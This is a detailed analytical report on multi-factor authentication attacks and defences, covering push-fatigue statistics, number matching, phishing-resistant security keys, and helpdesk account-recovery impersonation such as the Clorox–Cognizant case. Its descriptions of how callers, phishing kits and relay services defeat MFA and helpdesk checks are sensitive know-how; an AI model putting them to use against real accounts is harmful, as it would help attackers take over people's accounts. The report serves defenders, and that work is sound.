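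Tolbert, Hess and Nascimento (2021) tried similar attacks on 13 student volunteers for *Vulnerabilities of Multi-factor Authentication in Modern Computer Networks*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. The students thought they were judging the design of a puzzle website. They met the researchers on Zoom, controlled a researcher's computer remotely and logged in to an account the researchers provided. When a prompt arrived, a researcher held a phone up to the camera and asked which button to press. Ten volunteers received push prompts (the other three received codes by text message), and all ten approved the attacker's prompt.

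Four of those ten saw extra details meant to expose the attack. Two saw text placing the login on a Windows computer in Mercer Island, Washington, when they were using Linux in Worcester. One approved in less than a second and the other after about three seconds. The other two saw a screenshot of a desktop that did not match their own. Each studied it for over a minute before approving, but the picture was small and blurred, and one said afterwards that they would have spotted the difference in person.

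For prompts with added warning details, the project's conclusion that users "tended to rush through" is therefore based on two people. They had little reason to care about someone else's account, and a strange location may not have seemed wrong on a computer they were controlling remotely. Ten approvals out of ten are also statistically compatible with a true approval rate of about 70%. The project is useful mainly as a description of how people behave. For example, one volunteer, shown a second prompt right after the first, said "Good, it's me" and told the researcher to go ahead.

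| Source | Was the person logging in? | Possible warning sign | Acceptance rate | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinert | Presumably not | The prompt itself | About 1% | Users' first request; number not published |
| Cisco Talos | Not recorded | Varied | 5% | 15,000 attacks, each of one or more prompts |
| Mahdad and colleagues | Yes | Wrong service name and logo | 57% | 20 people, three plain prompts each |
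| Jubur and colleagues | Yes | Wrong location and address, extra prompts | 68% | 20 people, eight attacks each |
| Jubur and colleagues | Yes | Extra prompts only | 99% | Same |
| Tolbert and colleagues | Yes | Varied | 10 out of 10 | Ten people, one attack each |

The high rates all come from small groups of students or other educated young adults using accounts that did not matter to them. No study in the table measured how often employees at work approve requests in timed attacks, which is the rate a company would most like to know.

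### What repetition adds

Push fatigue attacks rely on repetition, so the risk grows with the number of prompts. Suppose a person approves each illegitimate prompt with probability *p*, regardless of earlier prompts. The probability that they approve none of *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that they approve at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is Microsoft's 1%, an attacker succeeds 9.6% of the time with 10 prompts, 39.5% with 50 and 63.4% with 100. The chance of success passes 50% at the 69th prompt. The risk looks negligible for a single prompt but becomes serious if the system lets an attacker keep sending them.

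These results assume that the prompts are independent, which may be wrong. Annoyance may raise *p* as the night goes on. If *p* began at 1% and rose by one percentage point with each prompt, 10 prompts would succeed 43% of the time. Suspicion may instead lower *p*, since a second unexplained prompt is harder to dismiss as a glitch. If *p* began at 1% and halved each time, the attacker's total chance would stay below 2% however many prompts they sent. Both patterns are invented, but they show that the acceptance rate for the first prompt is a poor basis for predicting the outcome of a long attack. The Uber contractor's eventual approval is consistent with a rising *p*, but also with a constant *p* and a persistent attacker.

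The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to approve, and the HIENA data are strong evidence against this. Jubur and colleagues calculated that repeating their unspoofed attack would raise its success rate from 68% to about 90% with two attempts and 97% with three. But four of their 20 participants fell for none of the eight unspoofed attacks, and nine fell for all of them. If every participant had had an independent 68% chance of falling for each attack, only about one in 20 would have fallen for all eight, and only about one in 10,000 would have fallen for none. If the four who resisted had continued to do so, repeating the attack could not have raised the success rate in this group above 80%.

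Differences in how readily people approve prompts could lower the estimates based on Microsoft's figure even further. If a tenth of a company's employees approve one unexpected prompt in ten and the rest never approve any, the acceptance rate for a first prompt is still 1%. But 50 prompts to a randomly chosen employee succeed about 10% of the time, instead of 39.5%, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked someone who never approves any.

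Such an attacker does better by trying other people. Employees who each receive one prompt and don't discuss it make roughly independent decisions, so the formula fits this attack better than it fits repeated prompts to one person. Sending one prompt each to 100 randomly chosen people gives a 63.4% chance of at least one approval. But the attacker usually needs 100 working passwords, and a single employee who reports the prompt might alert the company to the rest.

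Real attackers seem to spread their prompts across many users. In Duo's data, most users who accepted a fraudulent prompt had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. Cisco Talos infers that attackers send one person a few prompts and, if that person doesn't approve any, move on to the next.

The same data don't show whether people become more suspicious with each prompt, because if most attacks stop after a few prompts, most acceptances will come early whatever happens to *p*. Testing this would require the acceptance rate at each step, such as the share who approved a tenth prompt among people who had not approved the first nine. Cisco's overall result is consistent with Microsoft's, since five independent prompts, each with a 1% chance of approval, would produce at least one approval 4.9% of the time. The match may be a coincidence, because the article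 does not give the average number of prompts in an attack.

### How approving becomes a habit

Nearly all the prompts people see are genuine, and people deal with them quickly. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) analysed login records from the University of California, Irvine, from August 2024 to April 2025. Almost all of the 2,559 users were students, mostly of computing subjects, who needed Duo to access computers used in their courses.

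Excluding the slowest 5% of cases, users took an average of 7.82 seconds to approve a push prompt after the system accepted their password. Half took less than 6.67 seconds. In that time the prompt had to reach the phone, and the user had to pick up the phone, perhaps unlock it, and tap the button, which left a few seconds at most for reading. Of the 57 users who answered a survey, most found Duo easy to use but annoying. One complained about signing in several times a day but added that "it's easy enough to accept from the push notification".

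Users pressed "deny" after only 42 of 43,939 correct password entries, or about one in 1,000. Another 1,624 logins failed because nobody answered the prompt in time. The survey suggests this was often because the user didn't have their phone nearby. The records don't show why users refused, and some may have pressed "deny" by accident. Attacks were probably rarer here than on an ordinary company's login page, because the sign-in page worked only from the campus network or through the university's VPN.

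Duo's overall data suggest that malicious prompts are rare elsewhere too. The company handles more than a billion authentications a month, almost all of them benign, according to Duo Security's *Proactive threat hunting in Duo data*. Duo catalogued 15,000 attacks in a year, which is about one for every 800,000 authentications at a steady billion a month. The catalogue must miss some attacks, and not every authentication involves a push prompt. But even if attacks were 100 times as common and fell evenly on everyone, an employee who logs in twice every working day would face one about every 17 years. Attackers concentrate on people whose passwords they have, so a few employees face a much higher risk, while the rest can approve every prompt without reading it and rarely be wrong.

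*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. The best evidence that it affects security decisions over weeks comes from a field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 people installed and ranked three apps from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Participants saw an average of 4.7 of these lists a day, and a little over a third of the lists included a risky permission.

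Participants whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. In a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, through animation for example, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. People did better after a day or more without warnings, but not by enough to stop the decline. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to repeated warnings also dropped over five days and partly returned overnight.

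Vance and colleagues also review shorter experiments. In one, users dismissed a dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. In another, showing a box more often cut the share of users who noticed such a change by about two-thirds.

Some of the decline in the three-week experiment may have come from disbelief rather than inattention. Nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, so some may have read the warnings and concluded that they didn't matter. The researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. They point out that the group with changing warnings also suffered no harm but stayed more careful, which suggests that habituation accounts for at least part of the decline. A new design may regain someone's attention, but it won't convince a person who has decided that the warnings are pointless.

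App permission screens are most comparable to login prompts that arrive when the user expects them. In both cases, the warning is a detail on a familiar screen, so habituation is a plausible reason why so many people in the HIENA study missed a wrong location. An unexpected prompt comes at an unusual time, which a person can usually notice without reading anything.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning that they saw only once, and were less likely to heed it. The paper attributes this to habituation carrying over between kinds of message, and rules out fatigue. Phones show messages, news and advertisements all day in much the same format as a push prompt, so employees may answer prompts without reading them even at a company that rarely asks them to approve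 anything.

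## Choosing the prompt: number matching, added context and security keys

People get used to approving prompts without reading them, so designers have looked for prompts that nobody can approve without looking at the login screen. Number matching, which makes the person type a number from that screen, is a good defence against attackers who can only send prompts and hope for a careless tap. It is a poor defence against attackers who are in contact with the victim through a phone call or a fake login page, because they can influence what the victim sees and types. Security keys and passkeys protect against both kinds of attacker, as long as the account accepts no weaker login method.

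### Plain approval and added details

A plain push approval shows only that someone holding the enrolled phone tapped "approve", so a person who taps without looking lets the attacker in every time. An attacker who calls the person only has to ask them to tap. Relay attacks also work, as they did at Twitter.

Some prompts add details about the login. Microsoft's shows the app being opened and a location estimated from the IP address, according to Weinert. A careful person can use these details to spot a stranger's login, but people can still approve the prompt without reading them. In the HIENA study, 68% of attacks succeeded even though the prompts showed the wrong location.

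The details are also often missing from the screen where people tap. Mahdad and colleagues examined prompts from Google, Duo, LastPass, Microsoft and ID.me for their 2023 paper. Duo's notification showed the service's name and logo, but users had to open the app to see the location and time. LastPass's notification showed neither the service's name nor the location, and opening it added only a username. Microsoft's plain prompt gave the country but no city. On a smartwatch, users generally saw just a logo. Duo and LastPass also offered automated phone calls in which the user pressed a key to approve, but neither call named the service. The providers may have changed these designs since.

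Even a prompt that shows complete login details may not expose an attacker. In a relay attack, the login comes from the attacker's computer, so the location may look wrong. But the attacker can route the connection through an address near the victim, or a caller can explain away the strange location. If the attacker has malware on the victim's computer, the location and device name will be correct.

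### Comparing a code on two screens

Compare-and-confirm links the phone to the login on the screen only if the person compares the codes on the two devices. Nothing makes them do so, and a person who taps without comparing will again approve the login every time.

*Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) measured how often people skip the comparison. Each of the 65 participants logged in 24 times, half the time on a desktop computer with a phone beside it and half entirely on the phone. The codes had four or six characters. In a random half of the logins, the code on the phone differed from the one on the login screen, as it would if the prompt belonged to an attacker's login. Beforehand, the researchers explained the method, let participants practise on four logins with matching codes, and told them they could deny anything suspicious.

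Participants approved 97.1% of the genuine logins and 49.6% of the attacks. The approval rate for attacks was almost the same on both devices and with both code lengths.

This detection rate, which the paper describes as close to chance, is better explained by participants comparing the codes about half the time and otherwise approving without checking. If they had been guessing, they would have refused about half of the genuine logins too. The average doesn't show whether most people checked now and then or whether some always checked and others never did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 42% said they had always checked the code, 31% often, 25% sometimes and 3% never. Their approvals suggest less checking than that, so some of them probably overestimated how careful they had been.

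Jubur and colleagues conclude that compare-and-confirm is an improvement on plain approval. Their experiment had no plain prompts, however, so this rests on a comparison with earlier studies that used different attacks. Mahdad and colleagues tested both designs on the same people and found the opposite: participants approved prompts for the wrong service far more often with compare-and-confirm than with plain approval. The codes matched in that experiment because the simulated malware showed the victim a page with the attacker's code on it. The only clue was the service's name and logo, and the researchers noticed that people who had codes to compare were more likely to miss it. (The students may also have been warier of plain prompts in general, since they refused more of the genuine ones too.)

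NIST, the US standards agency, provides rules on logins for federal agencies in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). In the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, NIST no longer accepts compare-and-confirm, because people may approve without comparing. It cites push fatigue attacks as evidence that this happens.

The 49.6% rate does not apply to number matching, although the design tested in the 2025 experiment looks similar. Participants never typed a code and could approve an attack by tapping a button, whatever the login screen showed. If they had needed to type the code from their own screen, the server would have compared it with the code for the attacker's login and rejected it. Some participants suggested making people type the code.

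### Choosing a number or typing it

A prompt can show several numbers and ask the person to tap the one on the login screen. If it offers three, someone who taps at random approves an attacker's login one time in three. If the person has to type a two-digit number instead, a random guess succeeds about one time in 100. Some organisations use longer codes. *DUO Verified Push*, a notice from California State University, Northridge, describes a three-digit code, which a random guess matches one time in 1,000 and which expires after 60 seconds.

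A rough calculation shows how much number matching helps against push fatigue. Suppose one unexpected prompt in 100 gets a careless answer, in line with Microsoft's figure for simple prompts, and a careless person picks or types a number at random. The attacker's chance of success with each prompt falls from 1% to about 0.33% with three buttons, and to 0.01% with two typed digits. Over 100 independent prompts, it falls from 63% to 28% with three buttons and to 1% with typing. The real risk with typing is probably lower still, because few people would bother to invent a number just to dismiss a notification.

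Typing the number also protects people who are logging in at the same moment as the attacker. The victim reads the number on their own screen and types it into whichever prompt is on top. If that prompt came from the attacker's login, the number is wrong unless the two logins happen to have the same one, so the attacker's login fails even if the victim notices nothing. With a list of buttons, the victim's number will often be missing from the attacker's prompt, and a confused person may tap one of the others.

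NIST does not accept a list of numbers as a substitute for compare-and-confirm, because people can guess from a short list. Its rules require the person to transfer the code from one device to the other, by typing it or by scanning something like a QR code. They also require at least six digits and a limit on failed attempts. Read literally, these rules make Microsoft's two-digit codes and the university's three-digit codes too short.

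Researchers were testing prompts of this kind before push-fatigue attacks became well known. *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in “Just Tap” Push-based Authentication* (Prakash, Chua and colleagues, 2021) proposed REPLICATE, a family of designs in which the user repeats on the phone an action shown on the login screen. In one version, the user drags a picture of a key in one of eight directions, so a guess would succeed one time in eight. In others, the user taps a button of a certain colour, draws a pattern, or types two digits on a shuffled keypad.

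The researchers first simulated concurrent-login attacks on ordinary prompts with 75 pairs of users and attackers. Only 5% of people raised doubts, and most approved both their own login and the attacker's. Then 40 people tried the new designs in video calls, 30 of them using a laptop and a phone together. By the third attempt, everyone in the laptop group could log in by choosing a number, and 93% could by typing one on the shuffled keypad. With so few people, the true rate for typing could be from 76% to 99%, so typing may be no harder than plain approval, which everyone completed. Most participants were young and from a technology university, and the researchers expected lower success rates among the general public.

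The usability test included no attacks, so these success rates show only that people can use the designs. The designs' protection against attackers follows from how they work. Like number matching, REPLICATE assumes that the attacker can't control what the user sees on the login screen.

Mahdad and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. Their simulated malware displayed the number for the attacker's login on an imitation of the real page. When the prompt asked participants to choose a number from a list, they approved 59 of 60 logins to the wrong service. They had followed the instructions, but the number they matched was the attacker's. The study did not test prompts that require typing the number, but the same trick should work on them, because a person can type an attacker's number as easily as tap it. Forty per cent of participants said they never checked the web address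 of the page that showed the number, and only 20% said they always did.

### Whether number matching "eliminated" push fatigue

In his September 2022 post, Weinert wrote that number matching and additional context "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies of live customer environments. This is potentially the best evidence for number matching, because it concerns real employees and attackers. But he did not say how many attacks the customers faced, so readers can't tell how strong the result is.

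If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the true success rate *p* may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* for which this probability is at least 0.05, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If Microsoft observed 3,000 failed attempts, the success rate is probably below 0.1%, which would be impressive. With 300 failed attempts, the upper bound is 1%, which is Microsoft's figure for simple prompts. A hundred failed attempts would be very weak evidence, because simple prompts with a 1% acceptance rate would produce no successes 37% of the time. Repeated attempts on the same person aren't independent, so the effective sample may be smaller than the number of attempts.

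The word "eliminated" is also ambiguous, since attackers may have kept trying and failed, or may have moved on to customers with weaker prompts. The second outcome would still be good for the customers in the study, but it would be weaker evidence that the prompt resists a determined attacker. Microsoft also reported on number matching and additional context together, so their effects can't be separated. The typed number probably accounts for most of the effect, because people in experiments often overlook details.

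Microsoft had enough data to settle the question. *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (IT Brew, 2024) reports that Microsoft counted about 6,000 push fatigue attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023. If just 1% of those had targeted accounts with number matching, 50 days would have provided the 3,000 attempts needed for an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate. But the count doesn't include how many attempts succeeded.

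Data from other companies don't fill the gap. Cisco Talos reported a 5% acceptance rate for 15,000 attacks on Duo's customers, without separating plain prompts from typed ones. Duo's *5 critical security callouts* reports that more than 5,000 additional customers adopted the company's typed prompt in 2023 and prevented breaches, but it gives no rate or comparison group. The case for number matching against push fatigue is strong mainly because someone who can't see the login screen doesn't know what to type.

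### How callers get the number typed

Weinert wrote in 2022 that an attacker could get around number matching by sending the number to the victim by some other route, though the victim shouldn't accept it. If the Uber attacker did message the contractor on WhatsApp, he already had such a route.

Criminals now rent out software built for this purpose. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes kits that let a caller control a fake login page while talking to the victim. The caller poses as IT support and sends the victim to the page. When the victim enters a password, the attacker types it into the real site to see which second factor it requires, then changes the fake page to match. If the real site shows a number, the victim sees it on the fake page or hears it over the phone, and types it into a genuine prompt that arrives when the caller said it would.

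Okta concludes that such kits can defeat any form of MFA that is not phishing-resistant. It sells a phishing-resistant product, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound. A typed number proves that the person has seen or heard the number for a particular login, but not that they started that login.

Official US advice already treated number matching as second best. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends it as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant MFA. NIST states that prompts sent to a separate device are not phishing-resistant, and it requires phishing resistance at the highest of its three assurance levels.

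### Why a security key fails on a fake site

A *phishing-resistant authenticator* is a security key or passkey whose cryptographic response works only for the genuine site. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to it wirelessly. A passkey does the same job but can be stored on a phone or laptop. As with a push app, enrolment stores a private key on the device and the matching public key with the site. But with a security key or passkey, the private key is also labelled with the site's domain name, such as company.example.

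Logging in then takes four steps:

1. The site sends the browser a *challenge*, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator along with the domain name of the site it is connected to. It takes this name from the connection itself, so the look of the page makes no difference.
3. The authenticator finds the private key for that domain. Once the user touches the device or unlocks it, the authenticator signs a message that covers both the challenge and the domain.
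4. The site checks the signature with its public key, and checks that the challenge and the domain are its own.

Suppose a caller persuades an employee to visit company-login.example, a perfect copy of her company's login page. The attacker starts a login on the real site, receives a genuine challenge and passes it to the fake page. Her authenticator has no key for company-login.example. The fake page can request the key for company.example, but the browser blocks the request because it lets a page use only keys for its own domain. Even if she had enrolled a key on the fake site, it wouldn't help the attacker, because the signature would cover the wrong domain and come from a key that isn't registered with the real site.

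Even if the employee believes everything the caller says and touches her security key whenever he asks, he gets nothing he can use. She has no number to read out, and she can't find or copy the signature he needs. A draft of NIST's guidelines, quoted in Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, defined phishing resistance as protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". Every other design described here depends on someone noticing something wrong or on the attacker being unable to communicate with the victim.

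Push fatigue attacks also fail against security keys. When an attacker enters a user's password on his own computer, the request for the key appears on that computer rather than on the user's phone, and the attacker doesn't have the key.

### What a security key leaves exposed

Many accounts with a security key also accept a text message code or a push prompt, so that the owner can log in without the key. An attacker can use a fake login page to tell the owner that the key isn't working, offer one of these methods instead, and relay the code or approval. If a company hands out security keys but leaves the weaker methods on, logging in is safer only for people who never get tricked into using those methods. To get the full benefit, the company has to make the server refuse them, at least for important accounts.

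Attackers also target enrolment. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that has been phoning employees since April 2026 and telling them they need to register a passkey for Microsoft 365. The timing helps the callers because Microsoft has begun prompting users to register passkeys. The callers direct the employee to imitation Microsoft pages that collect the password and then whatever second factor the real site requires, including a typed number. Further pages keep the employee busy saving and confirming a "recovery key" that has no function in Microsoft's real process.

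Meanwhile, the attacker probably enrols his own passkey in the employee's account. Microsoft sends the employee a genuine email about the new passkey, but she has just been told that she created one, so the email looks like confirmation. Bordjiba inferred this last part from the kit's code, and Okta had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts. If the attack works as he thinks, the attacker gains a phishing-resistant way into her account.

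A company can require an existing phishing-resistant authenticator, or a computer that it manages, before anyone can add a new authenticator. Okta recommends rules of this kind to its customers. These rules can't cover an employee who has lost every authenticator and therefore has to ask the helpdesk.

Attackers can also steal the session token that a site issues after login. Cisco Talos describes Tycoon 2FA, a rented service that places the attacker's server between the victim and the real site. When the victim approves the prompt, the server captures the token, which may keep working even if the victim changes the password. A security key defeats this attack because the login through the fake site fails, so the real site never issues a token. The key doesn't stop malware on the victim's computer from copying a token after a genuine login. Malware that controls the browser might also start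 its own login to a genuine site just when the user expects to touch the key.

### Earlier measurements by Google and Microsoft

The largest published measurements of MFA's effectiveness come from Google in 2019 and Microsoft in 2023. They are now mainly of historical interest, because both companies collected their data before callers could rent the kits that Okta describes.

Google worked with two American universities on a year-long study of attempts to take over its accounts. When a login looked suspicious, for example if it came from a new location, Google asked for extra proof of identity. Google's *New research* (2019) reports that prompts on the user's phone stopped 100% of attacks by automated bots, 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Codes sent by text message stopped 100%, 96% and 76% respectively. The targeted attacks came from criminals who charged around $750 to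 break into an account, and Google estimated that only one user in a million faced that level of risk.

None of the users who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. Google did not say how many of these users were targeted, so the 3/*n* problem applies here too. The result also doesn't cover people whose accounts accepted weaker methods as well as security keys.

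The study is still useful for showing how much trouble extra checks cause legitimate users. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), the research paper behind Google's figures, examined 1.2 million of them. Difficulties with the checks kept 52% from signing in at first, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. People who routinely use a second factor do much better. In the university records that Prapty and Tsudik studied, only about 4% of logins failed because the user did not complete the Duo step.

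*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is a Microsoft study of business accounts from April to September 2022. It started with accounts that specialists had reviewed because of suspicious activity, and used a random sample to scale the results up to all accounts. It estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. Organisations that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways, so MFA may not account for the whole difference.

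The analysis of leaked passwords is closer to the situation of someone facing push fatigue. Its sample of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords included 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had definitely tried to enter. MFA failed in 1.44% of these cases. The failure rate was 0.97% for app notifications, 0.99% for codes generated by an app and 1.66% for text messages.

Notifications did about as well as app-generated codes. If careless tapping had been a major cause of break-ins, notifications should have done worse, because nobody can approve a code by tapping a button. This evidence is weak, since there were only about 113 failures across all three methods (1.44% of 7,861). Some of the notifications may also have used number matching, which many companies were already trying, and Meyer and colleagues did not report those separately. They gave no figure for security keys.

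### The designs compared

Approval times vary little between designs. Participants in the 2025 compare-and-confirm experiment took an average of 8.1 seconds to answer, though many were evidently not comparing the codes. The users of plain Duo prompts whom Prapty and Tsudik studied took about as long. Codes are more awkward when someone logs in on the phone itself, because the number and the prompt are in different apps. About a fifth of participants found comparing codes difficult, particularly when they had to switch apps. Security keys cost more to introduce, since an organisation has to supply devices, enrol everyone, replace lost keys and retire older methods.

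| Design | Chance that a blind response admits an attacker | Attacks it stops | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain approval | Certain | Use of a stolen password alone | Notifications failed on 0.97% of attacked accounts in 2022 (Meyer and colleagues) | About 8 seconds per login |
| Added details | Certain | None reliably; an attentive person may spot a strange login | 68% of attacks with a wrong location succeeded in the HIENA study | A little reading |
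| Compare-and-confirm | Certain | Some concurrent-login attacks | 49.6% of attacks succeeded (Jubur and colleagues, 2025) | Comparing codes, often between apps |
| Choosing one of three numbers | One in three | Some push fatigue | 59 of 60 attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled the login page (Mahdad and colleagues) | Seeing the login screen |
| Typing two digits | One in 100 | Most push fatigue and concurrent-login attacks, but not callers or relay attacks | Mainly the logic of the design; Microsoft's field result has no denominator (Weinert) | Seeing the login screen and typing |
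| Security key or passkey | None on a fake site | Push fatigue, callers and relay attacks, if the account accepts no weaker method | The cryptographic design; no exclusive users phished in 2019, number not published (Google) | Devices, enrolment and recovery |

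## Resetting an approver's credentials without giving them to an impostor

A security key defeats a fake login page, but people lose keys, break phones and forget passwords. *Account recovery* restores a person's access to an account after they have lost the authenticators it requires. It ends when a new authenticator is enrolled. Whoever holds that authenticator becomes the approver, so an impostor only has to get through the easiest recovery route to take over the account.

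Suppose a company's security keys never let an impostor in, but one helpdesk agent in 20 will replace a key for a stranger with a good story. An attacker who calls once has a 5% chance of success, and one who reaches ten agents has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the agents decide independently. A shared record of refused requests would help, because the tenth agent could see that nine colleagues had already refused.

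Some attackers call several times before asking for a password reset. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that agencies in four countries updated in July 2025, describes this pattern in the group linked to the MGM intrusion. Its members first call to learn which steps a helpdesk requires for a reset. They then call employees and helpdesks to collect the details they need about one person before asking for the reset. If an agent refuses such a caller but explains which answer was missing, the caller can look for that answer before trying again.

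The advisory recommends phishing-resistant MFA, but its list of defences does not cover how a helpdesk should identify a caller. This gap is serious because a reset gets around even a security key. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closer to addressing it in May 2025, after attacks on British retailers. In *Incidents impacting retailers*, Ellison and Whitehouse urge organisations to review how helpdesks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with extra privileges, but they don't recommend particular checks.

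### What the agent decides during a reset

A caller says that he is an approver, that he has lost his phone and that he can't log in. Before he has a working account again, the agent has to settle five questions:

1. Does he need account recovery at all? If he has only forgotten his password and still has a working authenticator, he can use it to set a new one. NIST doesn't count this as account recovery. The agent can send him to the self-service page without judging who he is.
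2. Is he the owner of the account?
3. How much should the agent reset? An attacker who already has the password needs only a new second factor. If the agent replaces both, the attacker needs nothing beforehand.
4. Where should the new password or enrolment link go? If the agent reads it out, the caller gets it, whoever he is. If the agent sends it to an address on record, the owner gets it, unless the caller has already persuaded someone to change the address.
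5. Whom should the agent tell, and when should the new authenticator start working?

The agent normally also removes the lost phone from the account. This is sensible if a thief might have the phone, which NIST advises organisations to assume. But if the caller is an impostor, removing the phone locks out the real owner and may stop warnings from appearing on it.

### Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant

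Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, used the IT services company Cognizant to run its helpdesk from 2013 until an intrusion in August 2023, according to CPO Magazine. Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million in July 2025. The complaint quotes recordings of the helpdesk calls, so it gives an unusually close view of how a helpdesk handled an impostor. But it presents Clorox's side of the case, and Carrier Management (2025) describes the transcripts as partial.

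The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* lists the checks Clorox says it required. Help-desk agents were never to reset anyone's credentials without verifying the person's identity. From January 2023, they had to use MyID, Clorox's tool for verifying employees and letting them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, they had to ask the caller for their username and their manager's name. After a reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager.

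According to the complaint, the agents did none of this on 11 August 2023. Someone posing as an employee called and asked for a new Okta password. When the agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's VPN, the caller said they had no password for that either, and the agent reset both passwords. The caller then said their Microsoft MFA wasn't working, and the agent reset that too.

The caller rang again the same day and had the Microsoft MFA reset a second time. In a third call, an agent reset the Okta credentials again. The caller also got the helpdesk to change the phone number that received the account's text-message codes.

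The attacker used this account to study the network and choose a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker obtained new Okta and Microsoft MFA for that person's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the cost of repairs at $49 million and its lost business at hundreds of millions. Insurers have paid Clorox about $100 million.

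Cognizant blames Clorox, and its spokesperson told The Record it was "shocking" that such a large company had "such an inept internal cybersecurity system". Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of helpdesk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The judge did not decide whether the remaining claims are true.

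Clorox's lawyers have a reason to make the attack look easy. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes them as writing that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". If they are right, the calls are poor evidence of whether Clorox's checks would have worked, because the agents never used them. Asking for a manager's name and a username would have stopped a caller who had done no research. But Security Boulevard attributes the attack to Scattered Spider, whose members do a lot of research, although The Record notes that no group has claimed it.

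The emails might have been more useful than the questions. The attacker may have been able to read the first employee's mailbox, but the manager's copy would have gone to a different one. A manager who read it promptly and checked with the employee could have raised the alarm before the calls about the IT security account.

Clorox also says that its service desk manager met Cognizant's team managers every week to go over the rules. If that is true, the team managers knew the rules. But the reset tools evidently worked whether or not an agent followed them. Software that kept the reset locked until the caller passed the check would have depended less on each agent's memory and patience.

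### Resets for top administrators

A reset does the most damage when the account belongs to someone who administers the login system. On 1 September 2023, Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* warned that attackers were calling helpdesks at several US companies and asking them to remove all second factors from highly privileged users' accounts. The attackers seemed either to have the passwords already or to be able to tamper with the company directory that checked them. Okta later confirmed that attackers had compromised four customers this way, according to TechTarget's *Okta: 4 customers compromised in social engineering attacks*.

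The attackers targeted Super Administrators, who hold the highest role in a company's Okta system. With one such account, they gave other accounts more privileges and reset other administrators' authenticators. In some cases they removed the requirement for a second factor.

The attackers also abused a feature that lets one company accept logins from another company's login service, which is useful after a merger. They connected a login service they controlled and gave a user on it the same username as a real employee. The victim's system then let them into its applications as that employee. They could repeat this for other employees, including people who approve privileged actions, without calling the helpdesk again or sending anyone a prompt.

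Okta recommends checking callers visually, alerting security staff when someone resets all of a user's factors, and notifying users of logins from new devices. Its most useful advice against this attack is to limit helpdesk agents' permissions so that they can't reset the most privileged administrators' credentials, because an impostor can't talk an agent into doing something the agent's account doesn't allow.

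### Ways to prove who is calling

Personal questions and employee numbers test whether the caller knows certain facts. The FBI and CISA list social media, commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases among Scattered Spider's sources of personal information, so knowing a date of birth proves almost nothing about the caller's identity. Employee numbers are harder to find, but they may appear on badges, payslips and internal emails, and an intruder with access to one mailbox could collect many.

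Asking the employee's manager to confirm a reset request is much better than accepting a caller who can name the manager. The manager may know, for example, that the employee is sitting ten feet away with a working phone. But the helpdesk agent has to reach the real manager, and the manager has to speak to the employee before answering. A manager who replies "yes, that's fine" without speaking to the employee has confirmed only that a reset sounds reasonable.

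On a video call, the agent can compare the caller's face with an identity document. This is reliable only if the company already has a trusted photograph, because a forged document can combine the employee's name with the attacker's face. NIST's rules let an organisation repeat only the comparison if it kept a copy of the original evidence or a biometric sample such as a face image. Software that alters a face in live video makes the agent's judgement less reliable.

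Sending a code to a device on record stops a caller who knows only facts about the employee. The FBI and CISA describe two ways attackers get around this check. They persuade a phone company to move the employee's number to a SIM card they control, or they call the employee, pose as IT staff and ask for the code. An employee who has lost their only registered device also can't receive the code.

A spare security key avoids most of these problems because the owner can log in with it and enrol a replacement without asking anyone. NIST requires organisations to let people register more than one authenticator and recommends encouraging them to keep at least two. A company should require its approvers to keep at least two.

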